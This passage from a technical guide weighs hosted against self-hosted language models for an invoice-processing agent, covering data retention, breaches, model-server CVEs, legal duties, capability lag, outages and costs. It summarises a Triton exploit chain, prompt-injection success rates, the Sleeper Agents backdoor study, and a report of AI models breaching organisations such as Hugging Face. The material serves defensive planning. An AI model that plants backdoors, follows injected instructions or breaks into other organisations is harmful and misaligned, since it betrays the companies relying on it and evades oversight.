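The same model can also be sold under different terms. Google Cloud sells Claude through one service that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the data processor (the company that handles personal data on a customer's behalf) is Google for the first service and Anthropic for the second.

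### What a self-hosted model still sends out

Suppose the pump manufacturer runs the model in its own server room. Data about Harrow Castings can still leave in several ways:

- The A2A task gives the credit firm Harrow's name and registration number, and the firm's agent may pass them to a hosted model.
- The currency converter receives the amount, possibly in another country.
- An outside tracing service receives whatever the host logs.
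- If the company's email runs in a cloud service, that service already holds the invoice.

The manufacturer should therefore ask the credit firm which model provider it uses and on what terms. Otherwise, the manufacturer could spend heavily on its own server while the credit firm sends the same supplier's details to the provider the manufacturer wanted to avoid.

With a hosted model, data exposure also depends on where the MCP client runs. OpenAI and Anthropic can both call remote MCP servers from their own machines, in which case the provider handles the tool traffic and any token the tool requires. Anthropic excludes this connector from its zero-retention terms, and data that OpenAI sends to an MCP server is subject to that server's own policies. If the manufacturer runs the client in its own host, the provider sees only the tool results that the host puts in the model's input.

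### Retention and training terms

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all promise not to train models on business customers' data without permission. They can still keep the data for other reasons, mainly to detect abuse:

| Service | What it keeps by default | Zero retention | What remains outside zero retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Abuse logs for up to 30 days, and longer for some features | With OpenAI's approval | Stored files and conversations |
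| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days, depending on the model | By agreement, but normally not for Fable and Mythos models | Flagged content, for up to two years |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | Flagged prompts for up to 90 days, and cached data for up to 24 hours | After the customer changes several settings | Queries sent to Google Search, for up to three days |
| Amazon Bedrock | Depends on the model | A setting for each region or project | Models that require retention, which refuse to run |

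Anthropic describes its default data retention in two ways. In *How long do you store my organization's data?*, it promises deletion within 30 days, while on its newer API page it promises not to keep conversation content for most models. A customer should assume 30 days unless its contract requires earlier deletion.

Zero retention covers only storage after the reply, so the provider's machines still have to process the text to run the model. The terms also contain exceptions. OpenAI, for instance, keeps images that its software flags as possible child abuse, and it can withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models after written notice.

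Anthropic made 30-day data retention compulsory for its most capable models in June 2026. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the rule exists because some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations on one forbidden prompt. Staff can read a conversation only through a controlled process, for example after software flags it, and a log records each access.

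Many regulated companies found this hard to accept. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced an alternative that lets the monitoring data stay in the customer's own cloud storage, under the customer's keys. Anthropic's software scans the data and reports problems to the customer, and Anthropic staff do not review it. OpenAI had previewed a similar system a month earlier. As described in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), that system sends OpenAI the type and severity of a problem but not the text. Both designs reduce the number of people who can read an invoice, but the customer still relies on the provider's description of what its scanning software sends back.

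### The same model through a cloud company

When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Bedrock customers had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, as InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS now keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and may review them, but no longer shares them with Anthropic.

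According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, eligible customers have zero data retention for Fable 5 and 5.1 until 31 December 2026. After that date, AWS will keep all their traffic for these models for up to 30 days. For OpenAI's models on Bedrock, except the open-weight ones, AWS keeps only the traffic that its software flags.

Google's terms are stricter for outside developers' most capable models than for most of its own. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* provides for logging every prompt and response for up to 30 days when customers use Claude Fable or OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra or Luna models. It also requires customers to share Fable 5 data with Anthropic, but Anthropic states that retained data on Google's platform stays within Google's environment. A company concerned about where its data goes should get a written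 answer from both before using the model.

Gemini customers have to check caching as well as abuse logs. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* explains that supported models may write cached data to disk by default. An administrator can turn this off for each project.

### Regions and subcontractors

A provider may store data in one country and process it in another. OpenAI offers storage in ten regions but runs models regionally in only three: the United States, Europe and, for a few models, the United Arab Emirates. If the manufacturer's British subsidiary chooses the UK region, OpenAI stores its data there but may process it elsewhere.

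Regional terms also don't cover what OpenAI calls system data, which includes the schema for structured outputs. If a developer lists supplier names as allowed values in a schema, those names may leave the region. It is safer to let the model return the name as free text and check it in the company's own code.

Requests can also pass through a provider's subcontractors. OpenAI uses Cloudflare to decrypt requests to its US and European addresses, and this happens within the selected region. On Bedrock, cross-region inference can send a request to another region, where AWS then stores any retained text.

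### A court order that overrode deletion

On 13 May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted the logs as evidence. Willison (2025) noted in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order also covered API outputs that OpenAI normally deleted after 30 days.

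OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy commitments. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection, noting that OpenAI's own user agreement already allowed it to retain data for legal process, according to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*.

OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and zero-retention API customers as exempt from the order. OpenAI had no stored text to preserve for the zero-retention customers.

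OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to a list of website domains.

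The publishers separately won access to some conversations in January 2026, when the court upheld orders for OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample excluded business and API customers. The copyright case was still awaiting a ruling in November 2026, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

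If the manufacturer hosted the model itself, a court could still order access to its logs, but the court would have to direct that order to the manufacturer, which could then argue its own case. OpenAI's API customers, by contrast, had their data retained because of a dispute they were not part of.

### Breaches at providers and their suppliers

In November 2025 an attacker copied data from Mixpanel, a company that analysed traffic on OpenAI's developer website. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists names, email addresses and approximate locations among the exposed data, but no prompts or API keys. A fraudster could use these details to send convincing fake messages to the people who manage a company's OpenAI account.

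In 2026, attacks on two outside software packages, TanStack and axios, exposed material that OpenAI uses to sign its apps. OpenAI reported that neither attack affected customers' passwords or API keys. Separately, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron took over several OpenAI employees' accounts and reached an internal code repository in under 72 hours. After they reported the flaws, OpenAI fixed them and paid a bounty on 1 September, according to The Hacker News (2026).

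API keys can also leak from a service between the company and the provider. *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a breach at the OpenCode Console, a service for developers, may have exposed customers' keys for those three providers. Someone with such a key can run up charges and may be able to read files stored under it. The manufacturer should set a spending limit on each key and give each application its own, so that it can cancel one key without stopping the other applications.

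These cases do not show how often breaches occur, and customers learn of a breach only if the provider detects it and tells them. Most of the cases involve OpenAI, but this does not show that its competitors are safer.

### Flaws in model-serving software

A company that runs its own model needs a model server, a program that loads the model and answers requests. vLLM and Nvidia's Triton are common choices for busy services, while Ollama is popular on single machines. LiteLLM is a gateway that can sit in front of them. All four have had serious flaws:

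| Software | Flaw | What an attacker could do | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | CVE-2025-32444 | Run code through an open port used by an optional component, Mooncake | Fixed in 0.8.5 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-62164 | Crash the server, or possibly run code, with input already converted into numbers | Fixed in 0.11.1 |
| vLLM | CVE-2026-22778 | Run code by combining a leaked memory address with a flaw in a media decoder | Fixed in 0.14.1 |
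| Triton | CVE-2025-23319, -23320 and -23334 | Run code without logging in | Fixed in 25.07 |
| Ollama | CVE-2024-37032 | Overwrite files and run code by making the server download a hostile model | Fixed in 0.1.34 |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2025-0330 | Obtain keys to an outside service that stores prompts | Found in 1.52.1 |

The security company Wiz found the Triton flaws and showed how they combine. Triton uses shared memory, an area that several programs on one machine can read and write, to pass data between its parts. An attack has three steps:

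1. The attacker sends an oversized request, and the error message reveals the name of a private memory area.
2. The attacker gives that name to a Triton feature meant for customers' own shared memory. Triton does not check that the area is private.
3. The attacker can now read and change Triton's internal data, and uses this to run code.

An attacker who controls the model server can read every prompt and alter every reply. At the manufacturer, the attacker could insert false amounts into the extracted invoices, although the finance server would still compare them with the purchase orders. The model server should be on a private network that only the host can reach, with no route to the internet, and its unused features should be switched off. Network limits are not enough on their own, because suppliers' scanned invoices still reach the server's image-decoding code.

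By default, Ollama requires no login and accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. An administrator who opens it to the network without adding a login gives access to everyone on that network. In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000 Ollama addresses visible on the public internet over 293 days. Many were on home connections, and one machine may have appeared under several addresses, so the figure does not measure how often companies make this mistake.

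### Tampered models and packages

The files that hold a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can carry malicious code. Older files often use Python's pickle format, which can run code when a program opens the file. The safetensors format removes this risk because it holds only numbers and a description of them. Some models also come with their own Python files, which the manufacturer should review like any other program or refuse to run.

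Websites that distribute weights are targets too. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a main source of open-weight models (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). The manufacturer can compare each file's hash with one the developer publishes elsewhere, then store the approved file internally. It should also pin the versions of its serving packages, because the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 reached users through a routine download.

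A matching hash does not show that the developer trained the model honestly. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A model could similarly misread invoices from only one supplier, and a release test might not include that supplier. The purchase-order check would still catch a false amount. Hosted models could have the same defect, and their customers cannot examine the weights.

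### What confidential computing protects

Confidential computing lets a company use rented machines while limiting what their owner can see. It works in three steps:

1. The processor, and on recent Nvidia hardware the graphics chip too, runs the model server in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read.
2. The chip signs a report containing a hash of the software it loaded. This is called attestation.
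3. The company checks the report and then sends its data over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.

This protects prompts from a curious administrator or from someone who breaks into the cloud company's management software. It does not protect against a flaw in vLLM, because vLLM runs inside the protected area and the attestation only identifies which program is running. Data the agent sends to a tool leaves the protected area. The machine's owner can still observe the size and timing of messages and turn the machine off.

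An attacker with physical access may defeat the protection. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used a device costing under $1,000 to read traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted keys from Intel and AMD systems that could be used to forge attestation reports. The manufacturer would therefore still have to trust the cloud company to keep its servers physically secure.

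### Legal duties

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies if an invoice contains personal data, such as a contact's name or a sole trader's bank account. Under Article 28, a company needs a contract with anyone who processes such data for it. The processor also needs the company's authorisation before it hires a subcontractor, so the company should read the processor's list of subcontractors and watch for changes.

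Articles 44 to 46 of the GDPR restrict transfers of personal data out of the European Economic Area. A company can rely on a European Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately, or on safeguards such as the Commission's standard contract clauses. For the United States, the Commission's 2023 decision covers only organisations that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. Choosing a European region reduces transfers, but under the US CLOUD Act a US provider may still have to hand over data it controls and stores in Europe.

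Financial firms in the EU have further duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025. DORA would bind a bank that ran the same agent as a pump manufacturer, but not the manufacturer. Article 28 requires the bank to keep a register of its contracts for technology services and to have an exit plan for services that support critical or important functions. Article 30 requires the contracts to name the countries where the supplier processes data and, for critical or important functions, to give the bank audit rights.

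A bank that hosts its own model doesn't need a contract with a model provider, but it still has a duty to manage the risk. Rented machines are also a technology service, so a bank that runs an open-weight model in the cloud still needs a contract that meets these rules.

### The manufacturer's choice

If the manufacturer already keeps its email and finance system on AWS, then AWS already stores every invoice, and running the model through Bedrock doesn't send them to another company. In Bedrock's "none" mode, AWS keeps no copy of the model's input or output. Claude Opus 4.8 supports this mode, and an administrator can set a policy that stops staff from choosing a less private one.

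Claude Fable 5 does not normally allow that mode. If the manufacturer sends 300 invoices each working day and AWS retains them for 30 days, AWS would hold the text of roughly 6,400 invoices at any time. This would be a second copy that an attacker or a court might obtain. The model only has to extract four fields from most invoices, so the manufacturer would need a clear gain in accuracy to justify the added exposure.

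The manufacturer can also reduce the data any model receives. The model doesn't need bank account numbers, because the finance system pays the account already on file, so ordinary code can remove them from typed invoices first. Scanned invoices are harder to clean, so the manufacturer could send any with a visible account number to a clerk instead.

The manufacturer would do better to run the model on its own machines if a customer's contract barred outside companies from reading, for example, part drawings attached to castings invoices. It would then need someone who can patch the model server within a day or two of a serious security advisory, even during holidays. If it has no such person, it should keep those invoices away from the agent and have a clerk enter them.

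## Hosted or self-hosted models: capability, uptime and cost

If the pump manufacturer runs its own model to keep part drawings inside the company, it has to choose one with published weights. That rules out the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The manufacturer also takes over the provider's job of keeping the service running, and it pays for hardware even when no invoices arrive.

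### How far open-weight models lag

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding how long ago a closed model reached the same score. Raschka (2026) did this on 3 December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using a general index of model performance. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the best open-weight model from a US company, was 177 days behind. In May, Epoch AI, a research group, put the average lag since January at four months.

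Open-weight models lag further behind on some specialised tests. The lag is six to seven months in computer security, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and about seven months in reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. An earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model for a public test, and the test's questions may end up in the training data. Private tests are therefore probably a better guide to how a model will handle a company's own documents.

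A US government test shows the same pattern. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared open-weight and closed models on the same tasks:

| Test | GLM-5.2 (open) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, public science questions | 91.4% | 90.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, public software repairs | 75.3% | 73.6% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
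| PortBench, private software rewriting | 41.7% | 43.8% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

On the science questions, GLM-5.2 did as well as Opus 4.8. On PortBench, where an agent has to rewrite a whole program in another language, it scored about half as high as GPT-5.5. CAISI switched off some of the closed models' safeguards for these tests, so the versions customers pay for may score slightly lower. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Open-weight models have improved since then, and *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) considers GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that companies pay Anthropic for.

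### Long tasks

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) expresses the gap as a difference in task length, measured by how long the work would take a skilled person. The length that closed models can handle doubles about every 5.5 months, and open-weight models follow 4.4 months behind. The ratio between them is therefore

2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

When a closed model can complete 12-hour tasks half the time, the best open-weight model can complete tasks of about seven hours at the same rate. Mozilla concludes that either kind can do jobs of under eight hours, but a 50% success rate is far too low for payments.

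The gap was wider in a simulated 32-step network attack that required a model to chain many actions together. TechInformed reports that in this joint UK and US government test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading US models averaged 28.5 steps. The later steps were harder, so Kimi K3 was further behind than the step counts suggest.

An ordinary invoice takes a clerk a few minutes, so the manufacturer loses little by using a model that performs poorly on day-long jobs. It would lose more on a month-end reconciliation, where the agent has to keep track of hundreds of records.

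### When a weaker model is enough

A weaker model is good enough for a job if it passes the company's release test and ordinary code can catch most of its mistakes. The manufacturer's fixed workflow meets the second condition because the finance system checks the extracted fields. A job that ends in an unchecked judgement, such as whether a supplier is about to fail, does not meet it.

Training can also make a very small model useful for a narrow set of tools. In *TinyAgent* (2024), Erdogan, Lee and colleagues trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters to plan calls to 16 functions on a Mac. Training raised its success rate from 12.7% to 78.9%, compared with 79.1% for GPT-4 Turbo, which is now an old model. However, the company may have to retrain the model whenever it changes its tools.

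The manufacturer may not need special training. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that could run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind frontier models. The manufacturer could also use a small hosted model without buying hardware.

### Resistance to hidden instructions

A model's ability to do the work is a poor guide to how well it resists indirect prompt injection. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, ran the same attacks against three closed and two open-weight models:

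| Model | Weights | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Closed | 27.2% |
| GLM-5 | Open | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 29.6% |

The open-weight model Kimi K2.5 resisted more attacks than two of the closed models, so a company cannot assume that a hosted model is safer. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models, including several small open-weight ones, and found that attacks succeeded between 3.2% and 41.9% of the time, depending on the model. A model's score on a general knowledge test was only weakly related to its resistance to attack.

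In CAISI's tests, none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. When software kept adapting the attack, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the US closed models. The result for adaptive attacks is more relevant to the manufacturer, because fraudsters can practise on a downloaded model without any provider noticing.

Paying for the largest model doesn't necessarily improve resistance to attacks either. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 describes an adaptive attacker that made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Without Anthropic's extra defences, it succeeded at least once in 31 scenarios against Fable 5.1, but in only seven against the smaller Sonnet 5. On a separate benchmark of fixed attacks, Fable 5.1 was the most resistant model tested, with a 1.0% chance that an attack would succeed within 15 attempts. The adaptive attacker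 had trained against earlier Claude models, so its results may not carry over to other developers' models. Even cheap models such as Claude Haiku 5.5 are improving, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*.

### Outages and withdrawn models

A hosted model can become unavailable because of a technical fault or because someone decides to withdraw it. The first three causes below come from the companies' own incident reports:

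| Date | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2025 | A routine operating-system update cut many of OpenAI's graphics servers off from the network | Errors in ChatGPT and the API for much of the day |
| 20 October 2025 | Software at AWS deleted the network address of a database service in Virginia | Failures at many companies that depended on that region |
| 18 November 2025 | Cloudflare distributed an oversized configuration file | Many users could not reach ChatGPT or Claude |
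| 12 June 2026 | A US export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable 5 did not return until July |

Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that the suspension came three days after the models' launch. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) describes Fable 5's return. A customer who had moved to Fable 5 at launch would have lost it for more than two weeks, far longer than any of the technical faults lasted.

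In 2025 OpenAI promised 99.9% uptime for Scale Tier, its reserved capacity, which allows about 44 minutes of downtime a month. If a provider breaks such a promise, the usual remedy is a credit on the bill, which doesn't cover the cost of late invoices. Published uptime percentages can also understate disruption. Statuspage, a common service for publishing them, counts an hour of partial outage as 18 minutes of downtime. The manufacturer should therefore log its own failed and slow requests.

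Rate limits can stop an agent even when the provider's service is working normally. Suppose each invoice uses 42,000 tokens (the units of text providers use to measure usage), counting the conversation each time the host resends it. If the manufacturer processes all 300 of a day's invoices in one hour, it needs 210,000 tokens a minute. With a limit of 100,000 tokens a minute, the same work takes just over two hours. The host should queue the invoices and slow down, because retries only use up the limit.

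Providers also retire models. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for its public models. OpenAI gave developers three months' notice before removing GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025, less than five months after release. The manufacturer should therefore expect to repeat its release test at least once a year, on the provider's schedule.

### Models that change without notice

A model can also get worse while the service appears to work. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three overlapping infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour after Anthropic changed how it distributed traffic. Another corrupted some output, for instance by putting Thai characters into English answers,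 and the third sometimes made the software pick the wrong next word. Anthropic's own tests did not catch the problem.

The manufacturer's nightly test might not have caught it either. With 0.8% of requests affected at random, the chance that even one of 50 test invoices reaches a faulty server is

1 − 0.992^50 ≈ 0.33

or 33%, and the model might still extract the right fields. At 16%, the test would almost certainly reach one. The purchase-order check protects the company better, because it examines every invoice.

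Some changes are deliberate. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said at launch that an older model, Opus 4.8, would answer some queries on sensitive topics, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rate depends heavily on the work. On the benchmark of fixed attacks, 23% of Fable 5.1's runs fell back to Opus 4.8, including about half of the coding runs. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, even professional testers could not readily tell which model had answered. Invoices for steel castings should rarely trigger this fallback, but the manufacturer can check by recording which model answered each request, if the provider reports it.

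### What fails when a company runs its own model

Open-weight models avoid some of these problems. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists private hosting and a dependable base that providers can't change among their benefits. Providers also can't withdraw or retire a model that a company has already downloaded. However, F5, a security vendor, points out that the developer can't repair the downloaded model either, so a weakness remains until the company using the model replaces it.

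The hardware will fail at some point. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 graphics chips. At the same rate, a server with eight chips would be interrupted about 1.4 times a year. A restart fixes many such faults, but if one needs a replacement chip that takes two days to arrive, that repair alone lowers the year's uptime to about 99.5%.

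Self-hosted models can also lose quality without producing an error, for example because of a wrong setting or overly compressed weights. To rule this out, CAISI repeated two of the developer's published tests on its own copy of GLM-5.2 before relying on the scores. It also found that mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without the developer's recommended prompt. The manufacturer should run similar tests after every update to its model server.

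### Five services in a row

The model is only one of the services an invoice needs. An invoice from a new supplier may depend on email, the identity provider, the model, the finance system and the credit firm's agent. If each works 99.5% of the time, their failures are independent and the job needs all five at once, the chance that they are all working is

0.995^5 ≈ 0.975

or 97.5%. One service at 99.5% is down for about 3.7 hours a month, whereas the chain of five is down for about 18 hours.

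If the manufacturer adds a second model with the same uptime, at least one of the two will work 1 − 0.005² = 99.9975% of the time. The uptime of the whole chain rises only to 98.0%, because it still depends on the other four services.

The two models may also fail together. If a tenth of each model's downtime comes from a shared cause, such as the network service in front of both, the pair is down for about 23 minutes a month instead of one. During the Cloudflare outage on 18 November 2025, using models from two providers offered little protection if requests to both had to pass through Cloudflare. A backup therefore needs a separate provider, network route and credentials, and a rate limit high enough for the whole workload. Its data terms must also be acceptable, because a contract that forbids sending a supplier's records to a company still applies during an outage.

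Before relying on the second model, the manufacturer should run the full release test and the injection tests on it, using the exact prompts and tool descriptions it would use live. Even an upgrade from the same developer can be worse in some respects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, but without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often of the models compared. If the model changes partway through a job, the host should keep using the saved invoice fields and idempotency key.

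The manufacturer's invoices can wait a few hours, so queuing them during a short outage is cheaper than preparing a second model. A second model is worth preparing in case the first is unavailable for weeks, as happened with Fable 5.

### The break-even calculation

Let V be the number of tokens a company uses each month, in millions. A hosted model costs hV, where h is the price per million tokens. A self-hosted model costs F + sV, where F is the fixed monthly cost and s is the running cost per million tokens. The two are equal when

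hV = F + sV

V = F / (h − s)

If s is as high as h, self-hosting never becomes cheaper.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists hosted prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If an invoice uses 40,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, it costs $0.32 + $0.08 = $0.40, and the hosted price h averages $9.52 per million tokens. The manufacturer's 6,400 invoices a month then cost $2,560 and use about 269 million tokens. Discounts for repeated input would lower this bill.

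The self-hosted figures below are planning assumptions, which a company should replace with its own quotes:

| Fixed cost | Calculation | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| Rented server with eight graphics chips | 8 × $3 an hour × 730 hours | $17,520 |
| Half of one engineer's time | $180,000 a year ÷ 2 ÷ 12 | $7,500 |
| Total (F) | | $25,020 |

The rent includes electricity, so s is close to zero. The break-even volume is 25,020 / 9.52, or about 2.6 billion tokens a month. That is nearly ten times what the manufacturer uses, and equals about 2,900 invoices each working day. The engineer's time alone would cost almost three times the hosted bill. A second server for backup would raise the break-even volume to about 4.5 billion tokens.

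The largest open-weight models would need a more expensive machine. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to F5. Stored at half a byte each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes, more than the 1,128 gigabytes of memory on eight Nvidia H200 chips.

This comparison still favours self-hosting, because the hosted price is for one of the strongest closed models and the self-hosting cost is for a weaker one. Companies also sell hosted access to open-weight models, and F5 lists DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.87 per million output tokens. Input normally costs less, so $0.87 is a reasonable upper limit for h. At that price, the break-even volume rises to about 29 billion tokens a month, over 100 times the manufacturer's use. The manufacturer would pay at most $234 a month to process its invoices.

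### Idle hardware

The formula also assumes that the server can handle the break-even volume. Suppose it can process 20,000 tokens a second, or 52.6 billion a month at full load. The cost per million tokens then depends on how busy it is:

| Share of capacity used | Tokens per month | Self-hosted cost per million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52.6 billion | $0.48 |
| 50% | 26.3 billion | $0.95 |
| 10% | 5.3 billion | $4.76 |
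| 5% | 2.6 billion | $9.52 |
| 0.5% (the manufacturer) | 0.27 billion | $93 |

Self-hosting is cheaper than Fable 5.2 once the server is more than 5% busy, but the server must be about 55% busy for self-hosting to be cheaper than the hosted open-weight model at $0.87. A server that runs only in office hours can be busy for at most about 171 of the month's 730 hours, or 23%, so it cannot be cheaper than the hosted open-weight model.

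Renting the server only during office hours would cut its cost to about $4,100 a month. The break-even volume against Fable 5.2 would fall to 1.2 billion tokens, still more than four times the manufacturer's use. The company would also depend on finding an available server every morning.

### Falling prices

A company that buys hardware or signs a long lease fixes its costs while hosted prices keep falling. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test, for example, fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

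The rate of decline varies with the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. List prices for the best models fall more slowly because each new model is also more capable. Anthropic charged $10 and $50 per million tokens for Fable 5 in June 2026, and 20% less for Fable 5.2 in November.

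Suppose a larger company uses 5 billion tokens a month. At $9.52 per million, it pays a provider $47,600, so a self-hosted server at $25,020 saves it $22,600 in the first month. If the hosted price of the same quality falls 13-fold a year, the saving disappears after about three months. If the price falls 3.2-fold a year, the saving lasts between six and seven months. The saving shrinks this fast only if the company would otherwise move to each cheaper hosted model as it appears, and each move needs a new release test. Even so, a three-year hardware purchase is hard to justify on price alone.

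### Mixing models

The manufacturer can use different models for different invoices. It could try a cheap hosted model first and send an invoice to Fable 5.2 only if the purchase-order check fails. If 10% of invoices need the second attempt, the monthly bill is

6,400 × $0.037 + 640 × $0.40 ≈ $490

compared with $2,560 for sending everything to Fable 5.2. If an engineer needs two weeks to build and test the routing, at a cost of about $7,500, the saving repays the work in under four months.

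Leaving out the second model might work even better. If a clerk costs $40 an hour and spends four minutes on each invoice, every extra percentage point of invoices sent to clerks costs about $170 a month. The cheap model alone would cost less than Fable 5.2 unless it sent 13 or 14 percentage points more of the invoices to clerks.

Routing adds another possible fault, because it can send an invoice to the wrong model. If the cheap model misreads an invoice number as another plausible one, the check may pass and the invoice never reaches the stronger model. An attacker can also write an invoice so that it is routed to the model that is easier to mislead. According to paddo, every successful attack in one set of Anthropic's tests ran on the fallback model, though on the benchmark of fixed attacks Fable 5.1 and its fallback failed about equally often. The manufacturer should therefore run its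 injection tests against every model an invoice can reach.

Mistakes matter more when the company routes by sensitivity. Suppose 20 invoices a day have confidential drawings attached and a model recognises 98% of them. The router would then send confidential drawings to an outside provider about once every two and a half working days. It is safer to have ordinary code check each invoice against a fixed list of suppliers and order types before any model reads it. Anything the code cannot identify should stay inside the company. If the self-hosted model is down, the router must hold these invoices or give them to a clerk, because switching automatically to the hosted model would break the contract that the routing is meant to satisfy.

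| Situation | Suitable arrangement | Deciding factor |
|---|---|---|
| A few hundred invoices a day, and outside processing is allowed | A hosted model | Volume is far below break-even |
| Mostly simple work with some hard cases | A cheap hosted model, with a stronger one or a clerk for the rest | Code can detect most failures |
| A contract bars outsiders from reading some documents | A small self-hosted model for those documents if someone can maintain it, otherwise a clerk | The contract matters more than price |
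| Tens of billions of tokens a month, day and night | A self-hosted open-weight model on a short lease, with a tested hosted backup | The hardware stays busy |
| Work that cannot wait through an outage | Two tested models with separate providers and network routes | Delay costs more than the second model |
| Long jobs whose results code cannot check | The model that does best in the company's own tests, with human review | Open-weight models lag most on long chains of steps |
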